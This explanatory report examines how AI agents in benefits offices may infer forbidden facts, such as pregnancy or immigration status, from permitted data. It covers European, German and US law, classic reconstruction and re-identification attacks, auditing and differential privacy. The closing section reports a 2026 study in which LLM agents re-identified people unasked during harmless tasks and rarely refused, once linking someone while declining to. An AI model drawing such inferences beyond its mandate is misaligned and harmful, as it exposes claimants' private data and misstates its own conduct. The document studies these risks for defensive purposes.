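These rulings make an AI agent easier to supervise, because an auditor need not prove that the agent drew a sensitive conclusion. The law already protects data from which it could have drawn one. But a surname can suggest ethnic origin and a grocery order can suggest an illness, so a strict reader could find sensitive data in almost any linked file. Deleting the obviously sensitive columns may not help. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* warns that organisations must also check whether their software uses proxies, meaning other data that stand in for the missing facts.

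Under one of Article 9's exceptions, a legislature can authorise the processing of sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards. It could therefore let the subsidy agent read insurance records to count dependants, but that would not authorise the agent to infer who is pregnant.

### New knowledge as a separate intrusion

Germany's constitutional court has dealt more directly with inference. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Palantir's analysis software, Gotham, for its police, who called it hessenDATA. It linked three police databases with sources such as telephone traffic data and the contents of seized phones. By late 2022 the police were using it in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access. Hamburg had passed a law nearly identical to Hesse's but had not yet used it.

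The Federal Constitutional Court held in *Automated data analysis* (2023) that such analysis can interfere with people's rights in two ways. First, the police reuse data beyond the purpose it was collected for, which purpose limitation governs. Second, the analysis can generate new knowledge, such as a profile of someone's movements or relationships, which the state has to justify separately. The court explained that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking, and the hours this took limited what they could find out, but software removes that limit. The court accepted automated analysis as a legitimate way to make the police more effective, but concluded that purpose limitation alone might then give too little protection.

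How much more justification the state needs depends on the data and the method. Looking up a named person and checking whether two files agree is a minor intrusion. The intrusion is serious when the police search for statistical anomalies with no particular person or danger in mind, or let a machine rate how dangerous someone is. Before a seriously intrusive analysis, they need specific facts pointing to a danger to something as important as life or liberty. A legislature that wants to let them start earlier must restrict the data and methods in the statute itself and explicitly rule out self-learning systems.

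Neither state had done this for its power to analyse data as a precaution against future crimes. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse's stay in force, under much stricter conditions, until 30 September 2023 at the latest. It did not decide whether the laws satisfied ordinary purpose limitation or had adequate safeguards for AI, because the complainants had not argued those points in enough detail. Hesse's software did not use AI, but bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court* notes that the wording of the law would have allowed it, and that the court set its standards on that basis.

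The ruling has not ended this kind of policing. GFF, a German civil-rights group that litigates such cases, reports that North Rhine-Westphalia extensively amended its law in late 2025, and that in February 2026 the court declined to hear a complaint against it. The police there may still use Gotham. Another case about Hesse is pending.

The Federal Constitutional Court said that purpose limitation alone may be enough if the analysis reveals no more than the authority could realistically have found by hand, only more slowly. At a benefits office, a caseworker who opened an insurance file to count dependants would probably notice the prenatal appointments too, so on a single claim the agent may learn nothing extra. But no office would pay caseworkers to study every claimant's appointments. Whether purpose limitation is enough would therefore depend on whether a German court compared the agent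 with a caseworker reading one file or with an office reading all of them.

### Risk reports on welfare claimants

The Dutch government's SyRI system was closer to the subsidy agent, because it used linked data to look for benefit and tax fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how agencies could ask the social affairs ministry to combine data from 17 broad categories, including tax, housing and property. A secret risk model gave points for suspicious features, such as two benefit recipients who had registered at different addresses but apparently lived together. If someone's score passed a threshold, analysts looked at the data behind it, and the ministry could issue a "risk report" marking that person as worth investigating. An earlier project had used water consumption to check the living arrangements of people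 on social assistance in 65 municipalities.

The ministry could keep a risk report, which is an inference about a person, for two years and had no duty to tell that person about it. The court held that a report has a significant effect on someone's private life even if no investigation or penalty follows.

The court accepted that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify linking data, and that the law stated its purpose specifically enough. It objected to the secrecy and to the way agencies decided which data was necessary. Without access to the risk model, people could not defend themselves against a report, and the court could not tell whether the model was biased against poor people or migrants. Each agency also assessed only its own data, and no independent body reviewed the combination beforehand, even though the risk reports were based on it. The same could easily happen with an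 AI agent. The tax office can certify that income is relevant to a heating subsidy, and the health insurer can do the same for dependants, without either considering what their records reveal together.

The judges based their decision on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and did not rule on the GDPR. They left in force the section of the law that lets agencies share data, and said that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. They also did not decide whether a risk report is an automated decision, which would give people extra rights under the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice later interpreted that term broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023), holding that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender relies heavily. By the same reasoning, an agent that gives a claim a high risk score might be making the decision,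 even if an official signs the refusal.

### Records and matches in US law

The US Privacy Act regulates the files agencies keep more than the conclusions they draw from them. It defines a "record" as information about a person that an agency maintains and that includes the person's name or another identifier, such as a number or fingerprint. Many of its rules apply only to a "system of records", a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by name or identifier. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, a blueprint for reforming the Act published in February 2026 by the office of Democratic Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes what these definitions miss.

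One gap is searching by attribute instead of by name. In the 1970s a federal commission found that the Veterans Administration had produced lists of names for another agency by searching for a psychiatric diagnosis, age and other characteristics. Because nobody had looked up a name, the search did not fit the definition of a system of records. An AI agent can do the same by asking for every household with a car owner who is missing from the claim. Courts have also held that an agency must actually retrieve files by name, not just be able to, before those files count as a system of records.

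Suppose the agent writes "probably pregnant" beside the claimant's name in its notes. The note is very likely a record. Appeals courts disagree about how closely information must describe a person to count as one, but the strictest require the information to reflect some quality or characteristic of the person, and a pregnancy should meet that test. Whether the note is in a system of records depends on how the agency retrieves it. If officials search the agent's notes by claim number, the note probably is in one. If the agent retrieves old notes because their wording resembles a new question, the agency could argue that the note is not.

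The Act has one rule that can apply to an inference even if nobody discloses it. An agency may maintain in its system only information that is "relevant and necessary" to a purpose set by statute or executive order, and the Act defines "maintain" to include use. An inference that an applicant is pregnant, for example, is not relevant to a heating subsidy. But presidents can add purposes by executive order. Trump's 2025 order on information silos has the broad aim of finding fraud, and the Agriculture Department cited it when demanding personal data on food-assistance applicants from the states.

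The matching law is narrower still, because it applies only when an agency compares separate sets of records. For a federal heating subsidy, it would probably cover the comparison that suggests an unregistered adult, which may be relevant to the claim. The agent can infer the pregnancy and the lapsed permit each from a single agency's file, so the law would not cover those inferences, even though neither fact is relevant to the claim.

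### The mosaic argument

US lawyers can also object to such inferences with the mosaic argument, which holds that the government may break the law by assembling facts it could lawfully have learned one at a time. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that police tracking a suspect's car with GPS for four weeks was a search, for which the Constitution generally requires a warrant. A passer-by could have seen any one of the trips, but nobody would have seen them all, and together they showed how the man lived. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012 on the narrower ground that police had physically attached the tracker to the car.

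In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone-location records. The government had argued that the records could not place the suspect at a crime scene without further inference. The court replied that obtaining records can still be a search even if police must draw inferences from them.

An older case involved something closer to linking datasets. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists asked for a man's criminal history, which the FBI had compiled from records across the country. Although much of the information was already public somewhere, the Supreme Court let the government withhold the file because it saw a vast difference between scattered courthouse records and a single computerised summary.

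The law professor Orin Kerr objects that the mosaic argument is very hard for courts to apply. If tracking one trip is lawful and tracking four weeks of trips is not, a judge has to decide where the line falls and which facts to count together. The argument also fits the subsidy agent imperfectly, because the agent combines data that agencies already hold, whereas *Maynard* and *Carpenter* are about how police obtain data and *Reporters Committee* is about whether to release it. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court has addressed this by treating the new knowledge produced by combining data as an intrusion in itself.

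### The Trahan blueprint

The Office of Congresswoman Trahan wants the Privacy Act to regulate purposes instead of systems. Its proposal would define a record as any information that someone could reasonably link to a person, alone or in combination with other data. The Act would protect everyone whose data the federal government processes, including foreigners without permanent residence. Congress could also drop the concept of a system of records, and the Act would then cover the agent's notes however the agency searched them. The proposal would expand the definition of matching to include correlation and inference.

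The blueprint would also abolish the need-to-know and routine-use exceptions, which agencies have used to justify very broad access. Congress would replace them with a short list of excepted purposes, such as dealing with data breaches, and specify the kind of processing each allows. Presidents could no longer create purposes by executive order. Agencies would have to keep their processing "necessary, proportionate, and limited", including when they combine data within one department. They would no longer need consent for low-risk uses, but high-risk uses could require express consent or a fixed deletion date.

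Trahan's staff considered sorting data by sensitivity, as European law does, but rejected it in favor of law professor Daniel Solove's argument that rules should depend on the harm and risk of a use. This suits inference, since an ordinary address can do more damage when an arrest team has it than a diagnosis does in a hospital. But Congress would have to assign a level of risk to every statutory purpose, which would be a lot of work, and it could not leave the job to an agency. The new matching rules would keep the law's present scope, so they would cover inferences about benefits, debts and federal staff but not those made for law enforcement. The blueprint's recommendations are meant to start a debate that continues into the next Congress, which convenes in January 2027.

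### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, two Oxford researchers, argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that even European law protects people too weakly. One of their examples is *YS* (2014), in which people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the document containing an official's analysis of their cases. The EU's Court of Justice held that the facts about them in the document were personal data but the legal analysis was not, so data-protection law gave them a right to check only the facts.

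Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right against "high-risk" inferences, which either damage someone's privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify but still influence important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to explain why the source data is an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could then challenge the inference. In the subsidy case, the pregnancy inference would fail on relevance, however accurate it was. The permit inference would also fail on relevance, and perhaps on reliability, because a benefit can stop on a given day for other reasons.

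The main objection to restricting inferences is that nobody can police them. A caseworker who sees a run of prenatal appointments cannot help inferring a pregnancy, and a language model may pick up on the same pattern without writing anything down. A ban would also prevent useful work, because agencies have to make inferences to verify a household's size or spot a stolen identity. If they had to justify every inference in advance, they would lose much of the benefit of an agent that can follow up something unexpected.

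This is a convincing case against a general ban, but Wachter and Mittelstadt ask only that some inferences be justified. An agency can limit what the agent reads, log its queries and forbid it to record or use certain conclusions, even though it cannot inspect a thought. Their proposal is harder to apply when an inference affects the result without appearing anywhere, because the agency cannot justify an inference it does not know about. For example, the agent might raise a risk score because of a permit it never mentions.

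### The three inferences under each system

The table is based on the assumptions that the agent may check only income, household size and address, that the subsidy in the US column is a federal benefit, and that no other statute applies. The German column applies the 2023 standards by analogy. The right they are based on binds all public authorities, but the court wrote the standards for police.

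| Inference | GDPR | German constitutional law | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant is pregnant | Health data, and not allowed for this purpose | Probably a separate intrusion if the agent screens everyone; uncertain for one file | Too irrelevant to keep in a system of records; outside the matching law |
| The permit has lapsed | Probably ordinary personal data, but an incompatible use | As for pregnancy, and more serious if officials act on it | The Privacy Act usually does not apply; outside the matching law |
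| An unregistered adult lives there | Allowed if the mandate covers such checks; possibly sensitive | Minor if the agent only compares two files | Probably subject to the matching law |

The pregnancy is the clearest case under the GDPR, because the appointments are already health data before the agent infers anything. Immigration status is not on Article 9's list of specially protected data, but a court might still find that a lapsed permit reveals ethnic origin. Where overstaying is a crime, the GDPR's separate rule on data about offences could apply.

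The example of the unregistered adult is the closest of the three to the Lithuanian case, although it looks the least sensitive. If the claimant and the car's owner are both women and the agent writes that they are a couple, it has recorded their sexual orientation. Writing "A second adult may live at this address" would be enough to prompt a check and would reveal much less.

All three inferences could also raise the problem that defeated SyRI if the agent turned them into a secret risk score that the claimant could not contest.

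The US Privacy Act excludes temporary residents, so it would protect the claimant only if the agent was wrong about the permit and they were actually a citizen or permanent resident.

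## How do permitted answers add up to a forbidden fact?

The three inferences about the subsidy claimant depend on judgement. An agent that finds a run of prenatal appointments has to interpret them, and it could be wrong. Many other forbidden facts follow from permitted data by arithmetic or matching, and an agent that writes its own queries can find them without any insight into people.

An agent can derive a forbidden fact from permitted answers in four main ways. It can calculate a hidden value from columns it may read, match nameless records to a named person, subtract one total from another, or collect so many statistics that only one set of records could have produced them. Most research is about outsiders who try to extract personal data from published figures. An agent inside government starts with more information than they do, because it already holds the claimant's name, address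 and birth date.

### Calculating a hidden column

Suppose the tax office tells the energy agency only whether a claimant's income is below the scheme's limit, not the salary itself. The agent can still open an employment table that lists hourly wages and hours worked. If the claimant earned €16 an hour for 1,800 hours, the agent can calculate a salary of €28,800. Overtime or unpaid leave might make that figure slightly wrong, but the agent was not supposed to have even an estimate.

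An agent can also infer a confidential fact by subtraction. A benefits table might show that a claimant receives €1,150 a month, including €600 for housing and €250 for a child, but omit the third payment because it is confidential. The agent can calculate that the missing payment is €300. If the government publishes its benefit rates and only the disability payment is worth €300, the agent can infer that the claimant receives a disability payment.

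An administrator who notices such a formula can block it by hiding one more column. But if each agency checks only its own data, as the Dutch agencies did under SyRI, nobody may notice the formula. Agencies also can't hide the benefit rates, because those are already published.

### Matching records without names

Agencies often remove names before they share records. The remaining data may include quasi-identifiers, attributes such as birth date or postcode that identify someone only in combination with others.

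For *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and gender. Hospital data that many states collected and shared often listed ZIP code, birth date and gender next to each patient's diagnoses, so anyone could match the two files. The list had 54,805 voters, but two genders, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birthdays make 365,000 possible combinations, so most voters probably had a combination that no other voter shared.

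Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, gender and birth date were likely to single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap without more detail about Sweeney's method, but suspected that part of it came from the 1990 data, which gave ages by ZIP code only for a sample of people and in five-year groups. Golle's lower figures are safer to quote because the paper gives the whole method.

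The share is so high because the day and month of birth distinguish people within groups that are already small. The typical American under 50 belonged to a group of about 200 people with the same ZIP code, gender and year of birth. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the chance that none of the other 199 shares that person's birthday is (364/365)^199, or about 58%. Golle found that ZIP code, gender and year of birth single out only 0.2% of the population, so an agency can remove most of this risk by sharing only the year of birth, as long as nothing else in the record narrows the group again.

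Being unique in the population does not mean that someone can find your name. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes how Sweeney's team tried to name volunteers in a public DNA project. Of the 579 who had given all three attributes, the team named 241, or 42%, from voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed that 97% of those names were right, allowing for nicknames. The volunteers the team could not name may not have appeared in the records it searched.

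If the health insurer removed names from its records but left birth dates, genders and postcodes, the subsidy agent could take those details from the claim form and look for the matching row. It would not have to search for a voter roll first.

### Subtracting one total from another

The agency might then block access to individual records and let the agent ask only for totals. Suppose the system also refuses to report on groups of fewer than five people. To estimate local need, the agent asks how many residents of one postcode receive a disability payment. It then asks the same question about only those residents not born in 1961.

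| Query | Residents | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the postcode | 40 | 7 |
| Everyone in the postcode not born in 1961 | 39 | 6 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Exactly one resident was born in 1961, and that resident receives the payment. Both queries meet the minimum, whether the system applies it to residents or to recipients. If the second query had also found 7 recipients, the agent would have learned that the resident does not receive the payment, so either answer reveals whether the resident receives it. The agent can get the resident's name from a claim form with that postcode and a birth date in 1961.

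Permitted answers can add up to a forbidden fact without anyone planning it. One official might ask for recipients by postcode in March and another for a breakdown by birth year in May, and an agent that kept both answers could subtract one from the other. Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage, where each response is within policy but together they disclose something that none discloses alone. They consider it the outcome that checks on single steps address least.

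A system could refuse queries about very large groups as well as very small ones. If a database holds only these 40 people, a query about 39 of them is in effect a query about the one left out, so a system with a minimum of 5 should answer only about groups of 5 to 35. The upper limit would not block the 39-person query in a national database, where 39 people are a tiny fraction of the total, and it does not work well in a small database either.

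Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, demonstrated this with an invented college that has 12 employees and a system that answers only about groups of 2 to 10. Someone wants to know the salary of Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. The system refuses to report on a group of one, so the questioner finds three totals that it will provide:

- All the men's salaries plus all the women's come to $194,000.
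- The salaries of everyone who is either a man or a female computer science professor come to $119,000.
- The salaries of everyone who is either a woman or a female computer science professor come to $90,000.

The last two totals add up to $209,000, which is $15,000 more than the college's total. Together they count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so Dodd's salary is $15,000.

Denning and colleagues call the description "male" a general tracker. If *k* is the minimum group size and *n* the number of people in the database, any description that fits between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people will serve. For a forbidden group C and a tracker T, the attack is

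total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone)

when C is too small for the system to answer about it directly. A similar formula works when C is too large. The same tracker works against every person in the database. One always exists if the database holds at least 4*k* people and they fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes, which is true of almost any database worth querying. Finding one is also easy. Denning and colleagues cite a calculation by Jan Schlörer, who had discovered an earlier form of the attack, that more than 99% of possible groups are often trackers if each value of an attribute is equally common. An agency could raise the minimum until no general tracker existed, but it would then have to refuse most useful queries, and other versions of the attack might still succeed.

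### Rebuilding records from statistics

Subtraction exposes one person or small group at a time, but an attacker with enough statistics can recover a whole table. Suppose a report on three claimants in one street gives their average age as 50, the median as 48 and the oldest as 70. The ages must add up to 150, so the youngest claimant is 32, and the three group statistics together reveal everyone's age.

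Agencies can make their answers slightly inaccurate to prevent this. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors are not enough. They considered a database that holds one yes-or-no fact about each of *n* people, where an attacker may ask how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". Suppose every answer is wrong by at most E. An attacker who asks about every group can then pick any list of yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within E, and that list will be wrong about at most 4E people.

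To see why, suppose the list wrongly gave a "yes" to more than 2E people. For the group of exactly those people, the list's count and the true count would differ by more than 2E. But both counts must be within E of the answer the system gave, so they can differ by at most 2E. The same argument limits the wrong "no" answers to 2E.

Nobody could ask about every group, since even 40 people form about a trillion groups. Dinur and Nissim's more practical attack asks about random groups, and the number of queries it needs grows only a little faster than the number of people. It recovers nearly the whole database if the errors in the answers are well below the square root of *n*, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 people. The attack requires a system that accepts queries about arbitrary groups. An agent that writes its own database queries has considerable freedom to define groups, unlike the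 reader of a published table, who has none.

Published tables can still be enough to reveal a forbidden fact if there are many of them. The US Census Bureau released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them about single census blocks, the smallest areas it reports on. It had swapped some households' records between places and assumed that combining people's records into tables would protect them further. Abowd, Adams and colleagues tested that assumption for the Bureau in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). They took 34 of the 180 sets of tables, turned every count in them into an equation, and used standard software to find lists of residents that satisfied all the equations.

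For the smallest blocks, anyone can combine the tables by hand. One table for a block in Yankton, South Dakota, shows a single resident, who is White. A second shows that this resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. No single table contains all of these details.

Larger blocks work the same way with more equations. When ages are grouped into bands, only one list of residents fits the tables in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, and an attacker can verify this from public data alone. When Abowd and colleagues left out two of the 34 tables, the number of people in such blocks fell to 83 million. Those two harmless-looking tables had therefore determined the records of another 14 million people.

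### The dispute over the 2010 census

The rebuilt records have no names, so Abowd and colleagues matched them to files that list people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. An attacker who makes a successful match learns the race and ethnicity that a named person reported to the census. The dispute is over how much of this an attacker could have guessed anyway.

According to *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Census Bureau researchers had said that an attacker with accurate outside data could identify 179 million people, about 58% of the population. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the Bureau had not compared its results with chance. The Bureau was then reporting that 46.48% of its rebuilt records matched a real person on block, age, sex, race and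 ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated blocks of realistic sizes and found that a randomly chosen age and sex would match someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right in 77.8% of cases. Together, these two methods would match 40.9% of records without any reconstruction. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* made a similar argument using real 2010 census data.

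Abowd and colleagues now concede that, for the population as a whole, the attack does little or no better than guessing the most common race and ethnicity on each block. When they used commercial data from around 2010 to supply the names, the attack was correct for 41% of the people it tried to identify, and guessing was correct for 46%. With near-perfect outside data, the attack was correct for 78% and guessing for 77%.

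They reply that a correct guess is a breach only if the attacker could not have made it without the person's own record in the statistics. In the 2020 census, 96.7% of people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as White. Anyone can use that figure to guess that a particular resident is White, and the guess would be just as good if that resident had never returned the form.

They therefore looked at the 3.36 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age band, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. With near-perfect outside data, the attack attempted 2.42 million of them and was right about 2.30 million, or 95%. Guessing the most common answer was right 2.5% of the time, but that comparison is almost uninformative because the group consists of people for whom that guess is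 wrong. Guessing in proportion to the block's make-up is a fairer comparison, and it was right 20% of the time. With the lower-quality commercial data, the attack attempted only 587,000 people in this group, but it was again right about 95% of them.

The critics were right that the headline number mixed exposure with lucky guesses. Their simulations do not undermine the result for these few million people, who stand out from their neighbours and have the most to lose from exposure. In 70% of blocks, only one reconstruction fits the tables once ages are grouped into bands. *A Re-examination* argues that a practically infinite number fit, which can be true of exact ages and of the remaining blocks. Even across the whole country, no alternative reconstruction could differ in more than about a fifth of the records.

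Ruggles and Van Riper also say that census answers are not very sensitive and are often available elsewhere. This is reasonable for race and age, but it would not apply to statistics on disability payments. Abowd and colleagues note that other census tables could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child.

### Refusing dangerous queries

A system can avoid some of these problems by keeping a record of what it has already answered. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, describes an auditor that checks each new query against all the earlier ones and refuses it if the combined answers would reveal something forbidden. In the postcode example, the auditor would report the 7 recipients among 40 residents and then refuse the query about the 39. An advantage of auditing is that the answers it allows are exact. An agency can also run the check afterwards on a log of queries,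 but that only detects a disclosure that has already happened.

A refusal can itself disclose information. Suppose the agent may ask for the highest payment in a group. It asks about claimants A, B, C and D, and the answer is €300. It then asks about A, B and C. If one of them also receives €300, the answer is €300 again and does not show what D receives, so the auditor allows the query. If none of them does, the answer would be lower and would prove that D receives €300, so the auditor refuses the query. But the agent can work out why it refused, and so learns D's payment anyway. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) describes this kind of leak as a recognised weakness of auditing.

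*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes an auditor that decides whether to answer a new query without looking at the true answer. It uses only that query and the earlier queries and answers, all of which the agent already knows. The auditor is "simulatable" because the agent could run the same check and predict the refusal, so the agent learns nothing about the data from a refusal.

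The drawback of such an auditor is that it has to refuse more often. It must reject the query about A, B and C no matter what they receive, because at least one possible answer would expose D. An ordinary auditor would allow the query whenever the true answer was harmless.

Auditing also depends on a complete record of the information an agent has. If two officials' agents send the postcode queries to separate auditors, each gets an answer, and the agents can later subtract one from the other. To prevent this, the agency would have to audit everyone who might share answers as if they were one user. Even then, the auditor would have no record of what an agent had read in a claim form or another agency's database. Early queries can also limit which later ones the system can safely answer, so an official with a good reason to ask about the 39 residents may get a refusal because a colleague already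 asked about all 40.

### Adding noise to the answers

Differential privacy takes the Lincoln County argument and makes it a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to statistics so that one person's record barely changes the published result. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

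P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S]

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much anyone can learn from one person's record. Changing the record can make a result at most about 11% more likely if ε is 0.1, and up to 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1.

For a count, the usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. One person's record can change a count by at most 1. With noise of scale *b*, a shift of 1 changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(1/*b*), so noise of scale 1 gives an ε of 1.

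In the postcode example, the system might report 8.1 and 5.2 recipients instead of 7 and 6. Laplace noise of scale 1 has a variance of 2, so the difference between two noisy counts has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The agent is trying to tell whether the true difference is 1 or 0. If it thought both equally likely beforehand and picked whichever was closer to the noisy difference, it would be right about 62% of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

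The protection disappears if the agent can repeat the queries and average the results. The standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of repeats, and the ε values of the answers add up.

| Times the agent asks both queries | Standard deviation of the average difference | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 200 |

After 100 repeats, the agent's guess would be right more than 99% of the time. Each answer still satisfies the definition with an ε of 1, but the guarantee for the whole session is only that one person's record cannot make a result more than e^200 times as likely. That number has 87 digits, so in practice the guarantee sets no limit.

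The system could give the same noisy answer whenever it receives the same query, but the agent can ask the same thing in different ways. It could count the recipients born before 1961 and those born in 1961 or later, then add the two to get another estimate of the total. The agency therefore has to set a total ε, called the privacy budget, for the whole session, subtract the ε each answer uses, and stop answering when nothing is left. A limit per session may still not be enough, because if the agent gets a new budget every morning, or ten agents have one each, the agency can still end up with all the answers. Lahjouji and Colaco list privacy accounting for an agent's multi-step sessions as an open problem.

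A budget also restricts legitimate work. An agent that needs 50 counts from a total ε of 1 can use 0.02 on each, which means noise of scale 50 and a standard deviation of about 71. That much noise would make a count of 40 residents useless but would hardly affect a count of a city's million residents. Differential privacy suits statistics about large groups because the noise for a given ε does not grow with the size of the group. The energy agency could use it to publish the number of subsidy claims in each region or to forecast next winter's demand.

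The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data, the attack's accuracy on the most exposed group fell from 95% to 22%, close to the 20% from proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households between places left it at 78%. Ruggles and Van Riper had warned that the new system would put errors into every statistic below state level and make the census less useful for research. Abowd and colleagues found the data accurate enough for drawing voting districts, its main legal use, but this doesn't establish that it is accurate enough for all research on small areas.

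Differential privacy is also designed to preserve general patterns. An agent could learn from well-protected statistics that most people whose benefit stops on the day a permit expires have lost their right to stay, and then apply that pattern to the claimant. That inference would be outside the agent's mandate, even though the statistics revealed nothing about the claimant's own record.

### Why noise cannot help decide a claim

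A decision on a claim has to depend on one person's record. The agent should approve the claim if the claimant's income is €1,000 below the limit and refuse it if the income is €1,000 above, but differential privacy requires the result to be nearly the same in both cases.

Suppose the agency insisted on an ε of 1 for each decision and wanted equal accuracy for eligible and ineligible claimants. The best possible procedure would be right with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. It would refuse more than a quarter of eligible claimants and pay more than a quarter of ineligible ones. To reduce the error rate to one in a thousand, the agency would need an ε of about 6.9, and anyone who saw the decision could then be almost certain which side of the limit the claimant's income was on.

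Lahjouji and Colaco describe a "utility-first" approach, in which an analyst states how accurate the answer must be and the system uses as little of the privacy budget as it can to reach that accuracy. This could help an agent that needs a regional forecast accurate to within 5%. It does not help an agent decide a claim, because a person who qualifies is entitled to a correct decision, and the system would have to use however much of the budget that took.

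Noise protects people from whoever sees the results. In the subsidy case, the agent has to see the claimant's real income before there is any result, so noise cannot protect the claimant from the agent.

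## Do AI agents draw forbidden inferences without being asked?

An agent that could infer a forbidden fact from permitted data will not necessarily do so. The classical attacks require someone who wants the answer. An official who asks the subsidy agent about heating demand does not want to identify anyone, but the agent might still identify someone during its analysis.

In a controlled test published in 2026, one agent drew forbidden inferences without being asked in most cases, and another did so rarely. Other experiments show that language models can match people in much larger pools, and that an agent with a memory gathers personal facts over time. The researchers used invented, simulated or public data, so their results apply only indirectly to a benefits office.

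### The InferLink test

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents combine quasi-identifiers to work out whom a nameless record belongs to. They call this inference-driven linkage and their set of test cases InferLink.

In each case the agent receives two small tables, one with identified people and one with anonymous records. Each table has ten rows and nine columns, and exactly one person is in both. The tables share five columns. Three of these hold broad attributes, such as the type of product a customer buys, and two hold attributes rare enough to rule out most people, such as an unusual pattern of refunds. Each table's other four columns appear only in that table, and the agent needs them for its task.

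Ko and colleagues discarded scenarios in which the tables shared a direct identifier, such as an email address, or in which one table was enough to do the task. They also required a plausible reason for the analyst to have both tables, so the agent never needs to break an access rule.

They made 60 pairs of tables. In 20 pairs the shared columns described personal traits and habits, in 20 they described times and places, and in 20 they mixed the two. They used each pair with three different requests, which makes 180 cases:

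- a harmless analysis, such as whether customers who review more products also spend more
- a search for anyone who appears in both tables, which one example presents as a fraud check on anonymous reviewers
- a search for one named customer in the anonymous table

Suppose an energy agency gives the agent its named subsidy claims and a health survey with the names removed, and asks whether households with asthma spend more on heating. This request is harmless, and the agent can answer it by comparing groups, without working out which survey respondent is which claimant.

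The three models were OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, all from 2025. Each worked as an agent that could open files and run code. A case counted as linkage if the agent identified the right person at any point in the conversation.

### Linking people during a harmless analysis

The table gives the share of cases in which each agent made the link, averaged over the three kinds of shared column.

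| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Find anyone in both tables | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Find a named person | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

During the harmless analysis, Claude 4.5 identified the person in 46 of 60 cases, o4-mini in 24 and GPT-5 in 8. No agent refused, which is unsurprising because the requests themselves were unobjectionable.

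The agents mostly did not need to link anyone to complete the tasks. GPT-5 completed 87% of the harmless tasks while linking someone in only 13% of them.

GPT-5 was able to link people, since it did so in 85% of cases when asked, but it did so unasked at only about one-sixth of that rate. o4-mini and Claude 4.5 each linked people unasked at more than half the rate they did when asked. This suggests that o4-mini probably made fewer unasked links than Claude 4.5 because it was worse at matching, which is also how Ko and colleagues explain its lower rates when asked. If an agency replaced a model like o4-mini with a more capable one, the apparent restraint might disappear.

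Whether GPT-5 held back depended heavily on how the request was worded. This is a problem for a benefits office, where officials routinely ask for fraud checks for good reasons. The agent would have to judge whether its mandate covered the check, and in most cases GPT-5 simply carried it out.

Explicit requests to re-identify someone produced few refusals. Claude 4.5 never refused to look for a named person, and it refused at most 10% of requests to find anyone in both tables. All 20 cases with mixed columns counted as linkage, and one also counted as a refusal, so in at least one conversation the model identified the person despite declining to, and the refusal did not protect them.

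GPT-5 was more selective. It refused a quarter of the requests to find a named person from times and places, and its linkage rate was 0.65, compared with 0.90 when the request named nobody. When the data held personal traits instead, it refused only 5% of the named requests. Ko and colleagues suggest that combining a name with places and times resembles surveillance, which safety training teaches a model to avoid, while traits look like routine analysis. If they are right, an agent would be more cautious with movements than with incomes and dependants, which make up far more of a benefits office's data.

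### Telling the agents not to link

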